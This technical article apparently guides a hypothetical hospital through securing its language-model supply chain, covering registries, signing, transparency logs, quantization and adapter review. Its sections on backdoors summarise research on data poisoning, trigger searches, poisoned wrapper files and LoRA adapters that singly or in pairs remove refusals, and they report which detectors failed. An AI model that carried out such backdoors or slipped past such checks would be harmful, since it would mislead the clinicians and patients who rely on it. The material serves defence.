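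Random tests find common faults well. If a fault affects a fraction p of requests, the chance that n random requests all miss it is (1 − p)^n. A fault that appears in one request out of 1,000 has a 37% chance of escaping 1,000 tests and about a 5% chance of escaping 3,000. But an attacker can plant a fault that only an unusual phrase triggers. Until the attacker uses that phrase, p is effectively zero, so running more random tests doesn't help.

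Finally, an authorised person compares the evidence with the intended use and approves or rejects the model. If the model is approved, the hospital copies the tested files from quarantine into the registry and checks their digests again. If it downloaded the model from the hub again instead, it could admit files that nobody had tested.

### Making the registry the only way in

These checks protect the hospital only if its servers cannot get models elsewhere. Its firewall should stop every computer except the quarantined one from reaching Hugging Face, ModelScope and other public hubs, including the separate addresses they use to deliver large files. Staff laptops need the same restriction, since a counterfeit like the fake Privacy Filter would run on them. Software packages and container images can also contain models, so they should go through the same review.

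The hospital can add a second barrier in the software. Hugging Face's library has an offline setting, HF_HUB_OFFLINE, that restricts it to files already on the machine. This helps prevent mistakes, but anyone who controls the program can change the setting, so the hospital still needs the firewall.

Custom code should be off by default, which rules out few models. When the hospital needs a model with custom code, a reviewer should read the code and store it in the registry beside the weights. If the configuration file refers to code in a different repository, the reviewer must copy that code too. Otherwise, the server could later try to download a newer version.

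A model can bypass these checks if the requested name is missing from the private store. Some artifact managers combine a private store and a mirror behind one address. If a server requests note-summary and the private store does not have it, perhaps because someone misspelled or deleted the name, the manager may search the public hub and return a stranger's model. Programmers call the equivalent problem with software packages "dependency confusion." In the "checkpoints" case that Checkmarx found, a missing local folder similarly led to a request to the hub.

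The hospital should configure its registry to return an error when it doesn't have the requested model. It can test the setting by requesting a model that exists on Hugging Face but not in the registry. If the request succeeds, a public source is still reachable. An error may delay the start of a service, but a short delay is safer than silently loading unknown weights. The hospital also needs a spare copy of the approved model in case this happens.

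### What theory says about hidden backdoors

A model that passes every file scan can still contain a backdoor, since the harmful behaviour may lie entirely in its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that in some cases no practical test can find one. They considered a customer who pays a dishonest contractor to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. For example, a bank might use one to approve or refuse loans.

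The most general result in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" concerns a customer who can only submit inputs and see the answers. A contractor takes an ordinary classifier and adds a hidden check for a digital signature. Someone with the secret key can make small changes to a loan application so that it contains a valid signature, which makes the classifier give the answer the contractor chose. The classifier behaves like the original on all other inputs, so the customer would have to forge a signature to find an input that reveals the difference.

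The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most cryptographers believe. If they do, then for every efficient test T, the difference |Pr[T accepts the honest model] − Pr[T accepts the backdoored model]| is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in the length of the secret key. With a long enough key, the customer could not tell the two models apart by asking any feasible number of questions.

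Unlike this customer, the hospital can read the weights, and a careful inspection might reveal the part of the model that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a narrower result for inspectors with full access. It applies to models trained with random Fourier features, a method that fixes one layer with random numbers and trains only the layer after it. The contractor secretly draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution and trains the rest normally. Even someone with the weights and the training data cannot efficiently tell the difference if a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors is as hard as cryptographers think.

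Modern language models do not use that method, so the theorem does not show that an attacker could hide a backdoor this well in the hospital's model. It also does not show that real backdoors are usually undetectable. It does show that no test can find every backdoor in every kind of model, because such a test would have to break the cryptography.

### Backdoors from poisoned training data

A model can contain a backdoor even if its developer is honest. Language models learn from huge collections of web pages, and an attacker can publish pages meant for those collections. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many such documents an attacker would need. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch on data that included documents pairing a trigger phrase with meaningless text.

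About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every tested size produce gibberish when given the trigger phrase, although the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The hospital's 7-billion-weight model is within the range that the team tested.

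The experiment tested whether models could be made to produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour. It does not show that 250 documents could teach a model to omit one particular drug from patient summaries. Many current models also have far more than 13 billion weights. An attacker would have to get the documents past the developer's filters, and the backdoor would have to survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Still, the study is a reason to ask how a developer selects its training data, because an honest developer may release a poisoned model without knowing it.

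### Searching open weights for backdoors

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive test of what a buyer could find. The researchers made about 800 backdoored models from six language models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Some of the backdoors made a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse, while others made it label dangerous messages as safe or write negatively about a subject. The researchers assumed that the person checking has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean copy for comparison and does not know the trigger. The hospital would be in much the same position.

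The simplest method worked best. The researchers added each of about 24,000 random tokens (words or pieces of words from the model's vocabulary) to about 150 test prompts, then ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. More sophisticated searches, which used the model's internal calculations to construct a trigger, never found the real one.

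The hospital should expect a lower success rate than this, because the researchers had put the real trigger in the list of candidates. Searching single tokens already takes about 3.6 million test prompts. Trying every pair of those tokens would involve 576 million candidates, and an attacker can use a longer phrase. Some backdoors have no special phrase. In one group of models, the trigger was any discussion of a particular famous person. A similar backdoor might make the imaginary hospital's model play down the side effects of one company's drugs whenever a note mentioned those drugs.

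Many strings also cause bad behaviour by accident. On one model that classified messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates changed the answer, so the trigger's high rank was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues found a way to filter out many of these accidental matches. They measured B, the strength of the model's internal signal for a behaviour such as refusing, and calculated σ₁, the largest singular value of the mixed second derivative ∂²B/∂θ∂x, where θ is the weights and x is the input. σ₁ roughly measures how strongly changes in the input affect how B depends on the weights.

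For each candidate string c, the researchers divided σ₁ with the string by σ₁ without it. This ratio was usually 0.80 or less for real triggers, apparently because they bypassed the part of the model responsible for refusing, and above 0.80 for most accidental strings. Filtering by this ratio removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the real triggers, but it can only assess strings that someone has already thought to try.

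Ordinary quality tests did little to reveal the backdoors. The backdoored models' average accuracy on four standard benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of that of clean models with otherwise matching training. Scores on one of the benchmarks, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, shifted by up to 10 points for some backdoors. The researchers suggest using such shifts as a warning sign, but the hospital would struggle to do so because it has no matching clean model to compare against.

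Trying to remove a backdoor without finding it can damage the model. When Hughes and colleagues deleted half of certain components, backdoors that suppressed refusals worked less often, but the models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by about a quarter. The same deletion weakened backdoors that changed the tone of answers, with a similar drop in scores. When the team deleted 90% of those components, the tone-changing backdoors became more effective, even though the models had lost nearly all their general ability.

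Other researchers have looked for traces of backdoors that can be found without guessing the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic calculated from the weights, without running the model. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger phrase. However, this result comes from one independent researcher's tests on two small models, the larger of which has about a twentieth as many weights as the hospital's. The ranking rules also failed against models trained to defeat them, though some traces of the trigger remained in the weights.

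*Trigger-in-the-Haystack*, a scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), relies on models' tendency to memorise their training data. It has a model generate text from nothing, because part of the trigger may appear in the output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviours in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of this idea on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This was a hard case for the scanner, which Hughes and colleagues describe as assuming a single fixed trigger phrase.

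A simpler method is to feed the model's answer back to it as the next prompt and check whether its behaviour drifts. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that this detected backdoors in five of six fine-tuned models, and that 92% of its alerts were correct. Repeating the same prompt worked for only one of 120 combinations of prompt and model. The hospital could run this test without special access to the weights. However, the method failed completely on one model architecture and has not been tested against more advanced attacks.

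The hospital could reasonably use several of these methods before admitting its base model. A positive result would be a good reason to reject the model, but a negative result would be a much weaker reason to approve it, because the hospital would still have to assume either that the developer was honest and kept poisoned data out of training, or that the tests happened to trigger whatever harmful behaviour the model has.

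## How names, hashes and signatures fix which model was approved

A tag can point to different files over time, so an approval attached to a tag carries over to whatever files the tag points to next. Suppose reviewers at the imaginary hospital approve the tag note-summary:approved while it points to a manifest whose digest begins with 7c1e. An administrator later moves the tag to a manifest whose digest begins with b940. The registry still lists the tag as approved and the servers still load it, although no reviewer has examined the new files. Mir2k's template swap and the re-registration of abandoned account names exploit the same weakness.

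Digest pinning prevents this. The hospital records the full digest in the approval and writes the same digest into the server's settings. The server requests note-summary@sha256:7c1e… and rejects any files that do not match, wherever the tag points. Staff can still use the tag to find the model. Every update now requires a change to the server's settings, which is some extra work but gives a second person the chance to review the change before it takes effect.

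If the server reads the expected digest from its settings, an attacker who can edit both the settings and the registry can replace the digest along with the model. A signature makes this harder, because the attacker would also need the reviewer's key or login.

### Signing and verifying a four-file model

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a format for signing a whole model artifact at once. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, and Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works. Suppose the hospital's base model has four files, with these invented digests:

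| File | Approximate size | Start of SHA-256 digest |
|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | 14 GB | 5f2a |
| config.json | 1 KB | 91c4 |
| tokenizer.json | 7 MB | d03b |
| chat_template.jinja | 3 KB | 2e88 |

The signing program computes a digest of each file, writes a manifest that pairs each file's path with its digest, and signs the manifest. It has to read all 14 GB to compute the digests, but the signature calculation covers only the short manifest.

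According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), the program stores the result in three layers. The manifest goes into an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about software. An envelope holds the statement and its signature. An outer bundle adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate. All three layers fit in one small file, called model.sig by default, which the hospital can store beside the model without changing the model's files.

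To verify the model, a server gives the program the folder, the signature file and the identity of the signer it expects. According to the tool's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, the program checks the signature first, then recomputes each file's digest and compares it with the signed list. The expected identity is essential because a server that accepted any valid signature would also accept a malicious model that an attacker had signed with their own key.

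If an attacker adds a line to the chat template, its digest changes from 2e88 to, say, a617, and verification fails even though the other three files still match. If the attacker also edits the manifest to list a617, the reviewer's signature no longer matches the manifest. If the attacker signs the new manifest with another key, the signer's identity doesn't match the reviewer's. Verification also fails if a file is deleted. When Red Hat signed a small IBM model, removed config.json and ran the check again, it failed with a signature mismatch. The hospital should also try adding a file, such as a Python script, to confirm that its own settings reject the folder.

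Signing each file separately would be weaker, because an attacker could combine version 3's weights with version 2's chat template, and both files would have valid signatures even though nobody had tested them together. Signing everything as one large file would prevent mixing, but a small correction to the template would then mean distributing all 14 GB again. With a manifest, the hospital makes and signs a new list, and servers can keep the weights they already have.

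A signature also remains valid after the hospital withdraws a model. If version 2 turns out to omit allergies from summaries, its signature will still verify because the files haven't changed since the reviewer signed them. The server therefore needs the digest of the currently approved version as well as a valid signature.

### What each signing method requires the hospital to trust

The simplest method uses one long-lived key pair. The reviewer keeps the secret key, and every server has a copy of the public key. The hospital needs no outside service, but it must protect the secret key for years and replace the public key on every server if the secret key leaks. OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), a podcast interview with Mihai Maruseac, who leads the group behind OMS, reports that version 1.1 of the signing tool added support for keys held on hardware devices such as USB security keys.

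An organisation can instead use its own certificate authority, which issues certificates, signed statements that link public keys to named people or systems. Many hospitals already run one for staff laptops and internal websites. Each server stores only the authority's root certificate, so the organisation can add a reviewer by issuing a certificate, without adding keys to the servers. However, anyone who controls the authority can issue a certificate in a reviewer's name.

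Sigstore, a free set of signing services, avoids long-lived signing keys. Google (2025) argues that the average developer does not want to manage keys or replace them after a theft. In Sigstore's *Security model*, signing works as follows:

1. The reviewer logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, and receives a token that proves control of the account. An automated pipeline can use a machine identity instead.
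2. The signing program creates a new key pair in memory.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that connects the public key to the reviewer's identity.
4. The program signs the manifest and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, a public transparency log, which records the time.
5. The program discards the secret key.

A server can verify the signature months later by checking that the recorded signing time falls within the certificate's short validity period. An attacker who later breaks into the reviewer's computer will find no signing key there, but one who takes over the reviewer's login can still sign as the reviewer.

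Sigstore's users must also trust its services. They check Fulcio's certificates and Rekor's entries against a trust root, a set of keys controlled by five keyholders from different companies and universities. If an attacker compromises Fulcio or the identity provider, Fulcio may issue certificates to the wrong person. Fulcio must publish every certificate in a log, and signing software must reject any certificate that isn't there, so the hospital can find certificates its staff never requested. But Fulcio does not search the log for the hospital, and Sigstore warns that misbehaviour by Fulcio or Rekor might go undetected if no third party monitors the logs.

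| Method | What each server stores | What the hospital must trust | Who could forge an approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | The reviewer's public key | Its own protection of the secret key | Anyone who steals the secret key |
| Organisation's certificate authority | The authority's root certificate and the reviewer's name | The authority, and the reviewer's protection of the key | Anyone who controls the authority or steals the reviewer's key |
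| Public Sigstore | Sigstore's trust root and the reviewer's identity | The identity provider, Fulcio, Rekor and whoever monitors the logs | Anyone who takes over the reviewer's login, the identity provider or Fulcio, though the logs should hold evidence |

OpenSSF recommends Sigstore but supports the other methods because many organisations have not adopted it. For a hospital with two reviewers and a well-run certificate authority, that authority is probably good enough. Sigstore is more useful to a company with hundreds of pipelines that sign models every day, because each pipeline would otherwise need its own key.

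### How a transparency log proves that it contains an entry

The transparency log Rekor uses a Merkle tree so that servers don't have to download the whole log to find one signature. The tree combines the hashes of all entries into a single hash called the root.

The operator of a log with eight entries, A to H, hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs to get AB, CD, EF and GH. The operator hashes those in pairs to get ABCD and EFGH, and combines these two into the root. To prove that entry C is in the log, the operator supplies the hashes D, AB and EFGH. The verifier hashes C, combines it with D to get CD, combines that with AB to get ABCD, and combines that with EFGH. If the result equals the root that the operator has signed, C is in the log. Forging a proof for a missing entry would require breaking the hash function's collision resistance.

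Such an inclusion proof needs about log₂ N hashes for a log with N entries. For a log with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash, so the proof for a log of a billion entries is still under a kilobyte. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends storing the proof with the model, which suits the hospital because its servers cannot reach the internet to query the log.

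A log entry shows that a signature existed by a certain time, but the log also accepts signatures on malicious models. The log is mainly useful for exposing signatures that should not exist. If an employee secretly uses the hospital's pipeline to sign an altered model, the entry will stay in the log, and the hospital can find it if someone regularly compares the log with the hospital's list of approvals.

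The operator could also cheat by showing different versions of the log to different people. One defence is to have independent witnesses check each new root against the previous one and sign it, so everyone can confirm they have the same log. Sigstore planned to build witnessing into Rekor v2, a redesigned log that costs less to run, but had not yet done so when it first released it.

### What a public log reveals

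Signing a private model with public Sigstore publishes a certificate containing the signer's identity, though it does not upload the weights. Anyone could see that a named member of the hospital's clinical data team signed something on a certain date, and how often the team did so. A pipeline's identity can include the name of its code repository, which may also reveal the project. The hospital could not delete this information, because the log is permanent. In a post on privacy, Sigstore acknowledges that some signers may want to disclose less, such as only their email domain.

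The hospital can avoid this by running its own Fulcio and Rekor, which OMS supports. The log then stays inside the hospital, but outsiders can no longer monitor it. An administrator who controls the log and its signing key could rebuild the tree without an embarrassing entry, and nobody outside would have an earlier root to compare it with.

A partial remedy is to send the log's size and signed root to an outside auditor every day. The root is only 32 bytes and reveals nothing about the entries. If the hospital later rewrites an old entry, it cannot show that the current log extends the one whose root the auditor kept. An administrator could still remove a new entry before the next report to the auditor. Sending the root every hour would leave less time for this.

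### Why signing only the weights is not enough

An organisation might sign only a model's weights, since they make up nearly all of its size, and leave the small text files unsigned. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) tests an attack that uses those unsigned files. The attack needs a wrapper, which is a script that puts the user's text into a prompt and formats the model's reply, and a separate metadata file that holds the wrapper's settings.

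The researchers hid a marker in the wrapper and put two hashes in the metadata, one computed from the marker with a secret key and the other from the wrapper's text. When the wrapper ran, it recomputed both hashes. If they matched the ones in the metadata, it changed the model's reply, for example by adding a banner. The model itself was unchanged, and someone who inspected only the metadata would have seen two meaningless strings.

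Without defences, the altered output appeared in 91% to 100% of cases on five recent models. When the researchers signed the model but not the wrapper or metadata, the altered output still appeared in 75% to 82% of cases. The drop is poor evidence that partial signing helps, because the attack does not touch the signed files. The trigger worked every time, and Arif and colleagues attribute rates below 100% to effects such as how outputs were displayed, processed or filtered.

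Accuracy tests would probably miss the change. On a standard test of classifying sentences as positive or negative, accuracy was 91.3% with the clean wrapper and 90.8% with the altered one. At the imaginary hospital, a similar wrapper could leave a summary intact but add "No known allergies" at the end.

The full attack needs a secret key in the deployment's settings, which an outsider may struggle to add. A simpler version with only a marker in the wrapper also changed the output, but a scanner could find that marker more easily. Signing the wrapper and metadata together with the weights blocks both versions if the attacker makes the change after signing. This follows from how signatures work, not from an experiment. Verification will still succeed if the hospital signs a bundle that already contains the malicious wrapper.

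The hospital's manifest should therefore cover every file that affects the model's answers. OMS can include configuration files and tokenizers. The script that builds prompts is often part of a separate application, in which case it needs its own signed manifest.

### Which models already have signatures

NVIDIA has the most complete published example of signing by a model hub. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has used OMS since March 2025 to sign all the models it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue. The models' pages show a "Signed" badge, and users can verify downloads with the open-source OMS tool and NVIDIA's certificate.

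One of these pages offers Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature on the files verifies against NVIDIA's certificate, so it shows that NVIDIA published them, but it is not Meta's signature. Under NVIDIA's instructions, users download the certificate from NVIDIA's own site. A hospital should download it once, confirm it through another channel and keep a copy. If the hospital downloaded the certificate again with every model, an attacker who controlled the site could replace both.

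In July 2026, OpenSSF described work with Kaggle to sign models as users upload them and check the signatures on Kaggle's servers. PyPI (2026) lists a technology preview of the signing tool from Red Hat, released in April. But Maruseac still described verification by PyTorch and similar software as a future possibility, and said hubs, frameworks and other tools needed to adopt signing more widely. A user who downloads a signed model today may have to check its signature separately.

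Even a signature from the original developer can reveal only changes made after signing. Google notes that its guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the training systems. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged colleagues' work by altering a checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model) from which training then resumed. If the developer had signed the finished model, the signature would have been valid despite the sabotage.

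With a private registry, the hospital can sign any model itself once its reviewers approve it, even if the developer has not signed it. The hospital's signature records the approval that its servers check. If the developer has also signed the model, that signature helps the reviewers confirm its source.

### Why quantized models are hard to verify

Many organisations run a quantized version of the developer's model, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Quantizing the hospital's model from 16 bits per weight to about 4 would reduce it from 14 GB to roughly 4 GB. The quantized file has a different digest, so the developer's signature no longer applies. Whoever made the quantized file can sign it, but that signature does not prove that the file came from the developer's weights.

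The hospital could check by quantizing the original weights itself and comparing digests. But popular models may not come with enough information to do this. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, excluding two that had no model weights. None of the remaining 198 recorded everything needed to reproduce its quantized file.

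None of the 198 repositories recorded the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and settings used to build the quantization software. GGUF has no field for this, so the researchers also searched the models' web pages. Only 19 pages named the release of llama.cpp, the program that commonly does the conversion, and none described the full environment. However, 148 repositories provided or linked to the original weights and any calibration data the conversion needed. The score of zero therefore reflects missing records and does not show that the files cannot be reproduced.

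The build environment matters because processors differ in how they round. llama.cpp divides the weights into small blocks and replaces each weight with a small whole number. Multiplying that number by a scale stored for the block gives approximately the original weight. To choose the scale, llama.cpp performs many calculations of the form a × b + c. Some processors do the multiplication and addition together and round once, while others round after each step. This small difference can change the chosen scale and therefore the file. An Apple computer and a Linux computer with a different type of processor produced different files for three of the four formats that Liu and Tsai compared.

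Turning off the combined calculation made all four formats match. It had no clear effect on quality in the one model tested. That model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750. llama.cpp does not turn off the combined calculation by default.

### Reproducing eight published files

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight quantized files from four of the repositories. Using only the information on the model pages, they succeeded with one. They then supplied two omitted settings, the rounding behaviour and the list of model parts the publisher had stored at higher precision. With these, they reproduced the weights exactly in seven of the eight files on x86 processors, the kind in most servers, and in five of the eight on the Apple computer's ARM processor.

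The remaining file came from an older release of llama.cpp that adapted its code to the processor it was compiled on, and none of the researchers' configurations matched. All four repositories belonged to one publisher who disclosed more than most, so seven out of eight can't be assumed to hold for GGUF models in general.

The researchers also could not reproduce the calibration file exactly. This file records which weights matter most when the model processes sample text, and the quantizer uses it to decide where accuracy is most important. When the researchers recomputed the file from the same sample text, none of its 186 sets of values exactly matched the published version. Using the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors, the arrays that hold its weights. A publisher therefore has to supply the calibration file itself, not just the sample text, and record its digest.

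Ignoring small differences between an official file and the hospital's own version could let tampering go unnoticed. Liu and Tsai found that their statistical test could mistake random changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights for ordinary rounding differences. In one small model, that was about 2 million of the 1.1 billion weights stored in the format they tested. A targeted attack needed to change much less. By slightly changing the numbers for one word, they got a model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and their test missed it. The method worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

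Checking a random sample of the file is no better at catching small changes. If an attacker alters m of a model's N blocks and the hospital checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one altered block is at least 1 − e^(−km/N). A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million of the blocks that llama.cpp uses. If 100 of them are altered, the hospital would have to check about 810,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. Reproducing the whole file is simpler and would reveal even a single altered weight.

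### Quantizing internally or signing the recipe

The hospital can avoid most of this by quantizing the model itself. It admits the original 14 GB version, runs a fixed release of the quantizer on an isolated computer, and signs the output. It then has to trust that computer instead of an outside publisher. To check the result, it can run the same conversion on a second computer, with the combined calculation turned off on both. If the digests differ, something went wrong on one of them.

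If the hospital prefers a ready-made file, it can ask the publisher for a signed manifest that records how to reproduce it. Liu and Tsai recommend that such a manifest include:

- the digest of the original weights
- the precision chosen for each part of the model
- the digest of the exact calibration file
- the quantizer's release and build settings
- the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata

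Independent groups could then repeat the conversion and publish their results in a transparency log, which would spare each hospital from doing it.

Existing proposals cover only part of this. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a signed record with the digests of the original model, the quantized model and the quantization program, along with the error in each layer. It is an individual draft with no formal standing as an internet standard. The program's digest identifies the software but contains no instructions for building an equivalent copy on another type of computer. Limits on the error could also miss a small, targeted change like the one in the "hot" example.

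OpenSSF wants OMS version 2 to hold several signed claims in one file, including claims that one model is a quantized version of another. One proposal puts each claim on its own line. Maruseac points out that somebody could delete a line. The remaining signatures would still be valid, so if the deleted line recorded a failed safety test, the hospital might never know about the test. A signature over the complete list would reveal the deletion.

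Quantizing the model internally and keeping a complete manifest do not protect the hospital from malicious original weights. Researchers have designed models that behave normally at full precision but misbehave once quantized. Sharif cites a success rate of 88.7% for such an attack, although Liu and Tsai could not get a published version of one to work in a preliminary test on a small model. Even an honest conversion would trigger the attack, and the resulting file would pass every digest and signature check. The hospital should repeat its behavioural tests on the quantized file that its servers will load, because the signature shows who vouched for the file but not whether the model is safe to use on patient records.

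## Why adapters need their own records and checks

The imaginary hospital's signature on its base model does not cover the adapter that its data team trained on patient notes. The adapter is a much smaller file, but it can change any answer the model gives. Reviewers also cannot judge the adapter on its own, because its effect depends on the model it modifies.

### How low-rank adaptation works

Most of a language model's weights are in large grids of numbers called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each original matrix W as it is and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A. The model then uses

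W′ = W + sBA

where s is a scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 numbers. In a rank-16 adapter, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many as W. Their product BA is the same size as W, so the adapter can still change every number in it. The changes are not independent, because every column of BA is a mixture of the same 16 columns of B.

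Many adapters modify only some of a model's matrices, which makes the files even smaller. *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a size of about 10 MB for an adapter to Llama-2-7B, a 14 GB model like the hospital's. Small adapters are easy to train and share. *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,909 shared adapters for one version of Llama 2 on Hugging Face in May 2025, 96% of which used LoRA.

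A server can merge an adapter into the base model by adding sBA to W once, which produces a new 14 GB model with a new digest. Or it can keep the adapter separate and add its effect during each calculation, so that many adapters share one copy of the base model. The hospital could then have one adapter for discharge letters and another for radiology reports, each trained on the relevant department's records. It might change its base model once a year but train a new adapter every month, and each new adapter needs a review.

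### Why the base model and scaling matter

An adapter is a set of changes to a particular model's weights. It may load without an error on another model whose matrices are the same size, but its changes will not suit that model's weights.

Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, examined an adapter whose web page presented it as compatible with Llama 3.1, although its configuration file named Llama 3 as the base. They merged four suitable adapters into Llama 3.1, and the resulting model solved 61.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a school-level maths test. When they added the Llama 3 adapter, the score fell to 38.1%. The researchers attribute this drop to the wrong base, but they report no test of the adapter on Llama 3. The adapter also changed the weights much more than the other four did, which may explain part of the drop.

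A quick trial would have missed the problem. On ten short prompts, Llama 3.1 with the mismatched adapter chose the same next token as the unmodified model 80% of the time. With the four suitable adapters, the figure ranged from 60% to 80%. Only comparing the base model named in the configuration file with the one in use revealed the mismatch.

Such mismatches are easy to come across. Aharon and colleagues searched Hugging Face for Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B v0.3 adapters and randomly sampled 80 of the results. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 named a different base model and 11 had almost no effect on the weights. Only six of the 80 passed both of the researchers' checks. Many of the others may work well on the base model they name, so the result measures the risk of choosing an adapter by search, not the share of adapters that are defective.

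The hospital should record the base model's digest as well as its name, because the files published under a name can change. If the hospital's servers run a quantized version, reviewers need to test the adapter with that version too.

The scaling factor also affects the result. It is usually α/r, where r is the rank and α is a number in the adapter's configuration file, but some adapters use α/√r. When the rank and α are both 16, the first formula gives 1 and the second gives 4. Because a single setting can make the adapter's changes four times as large, the adapter's manifest must include the configuration file.

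Someone merging adapters can also set the strength of each one, and the adapter files don't record this choice. In a separate run of the four-adapter merge, Aharon and colleagues found that full strength cut the GSM8K score from 70.7% to 60.3% and the score on a programming test from 62.8% to 44.5%. At half strength, the scores were 70.5% and 56.1%. The adapter files were the same both times, so their digests were too.

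### Backdoored adapters

A backdoored adapter can do its advertised job well. In Liu and colleagues' 2024 experiments, an adapter for Llama-2-7B raised the model's score on a programming test from 17.4% to 19.4%, almost as much as a clean adapter did. It also made the model mention Amazon in 85% of its answers to questions about OpenAI. Similarly, a medical adapter could promote one company's drug whenever a note described a certain symptom.

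LoRATK, a later attack by several of the same researchers, makes such adapters easy to produce in large numbers. The attacker trains a backdoor once and then merges it, without further training, into useful adapters that other people have published. People may hesitate to download an unknown 14 GB model when well-known developers offer tested ones, but they often try unknown adapters because these are small and advertised for a particular skill.

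Liu and colleagues tested three kinds of backdoor, which made the model refuse ordinary requests, give hostile answers or comply with harmful requests. The table shows averages for their recommended version of the attack on two models.

| Model and task | Score with clean adapter | Score with backdoored adapter | Backdoor success when triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, common-sense questions | 87.5% | 84.7% | 95.8% |
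| Llama 3.1 8B, medical questions | 65.0% | 62.5% | 98.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | 43.7% | 34.0% | 99.6% |
| Mistral 7B, common-sense questions | 86.2% | 85.7% | 72.6% |
| Mistral 7B, medical questions | 60.0% | 57.5% | 99.4% |
| Mistral 7B, programming | 34.3% | 26.3% | 99.4% |

Each prompt had three trigger phrases in the Mistral tests but only one in the Llama tests, so the backdoor success rates for the two models are not directly comparable. On a third model, Qwen2.5 14B, the backdoors worked about 97% of the time. The team ran each experiment only once, so small differences between results may be due to chance.

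A reviewer might notice the 8-to-10-point loss in programming, but probably not the 2.5-point loss on medical questions. Someone who downloads the adapter has no clean copy to compare it with and would see only that it improves on the base model.

The defences the researchers tried did little. One was to merge in a safety adapter, which was designed to reduce visibly toxic language, not to remove backdoors. On Llama 3.1, this reduced the backdoor's success rate from 99.6% to 90.6% with a medical adapter and to 98.5% with a programming one. The researchers also compared the perplexity of text from clean and backdoored models, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. It averaged 7.88 for clean models and 8.16 for backdoored ones, a difference too small to identify a backdoored adapter without many false alarms.

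Other researchers report similar results. *When LoRA Betrays* describes backdoor attacks on image generators, delivered through adapters, that succeeded 99.8% of the time. Hepburn (2026), in *LoRA backdoor threat*, describes a 35 MB adapter that turned a trusted model into a tool for secretly stealing data. Hepburn's article, published on Red Hat's site, recommends Red Hat's products as the defence, but the threat is relevant to any hospital that lets a model use tools or send messages.

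### Adapters that are harmful only together

Testing adapters separately can miss an attack split between two of them. In *Colluding LoRA*, Ding (2026) trained pairs of adapters that behave normally alone but stop a model from refusing harmful requests when loaded together. One adapter in each pair changed the model's writing style and the other helped with maths. The attack needs no trigger phrase because loading both adapters activates it.

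Ding tested the pairs on Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. With either adapter alone, none of the models complied with any request in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. With both adapters, they complied with 98.2% to 100% of the requests according to one automatic judge, and 80.4% to 91.1% according to another. The attack was weaker on HarmBench, a harder set of requests that Ding had not used in training. According to the second judge, the models gave harmful answers to between 47.8% and 68.6% of these requests with both adapters, and to at most 10.5% with either one alone. With both adapters, each model's score on a general knowledge test stayed within one point of the unmodified model's.

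Two tools that inspect an adapter's weights did not detect the attack. PEFTGuard, a program trained to recognise backdoored adapters, classified both members of the Llama pair as benign, though its training data contained no attacks of this kind. SafeLoRA, which measures whether an adapter pushes a model towards or away from safe behaviour, gave the pair scores too close to those of ordinary adapters to distinguish them.

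The attacker still has to get someone to load both adapters, perhaps by recommending them as a set. The attack did not activate when Ding combined either adapter with an unrelated coding adapter on Llama 3.

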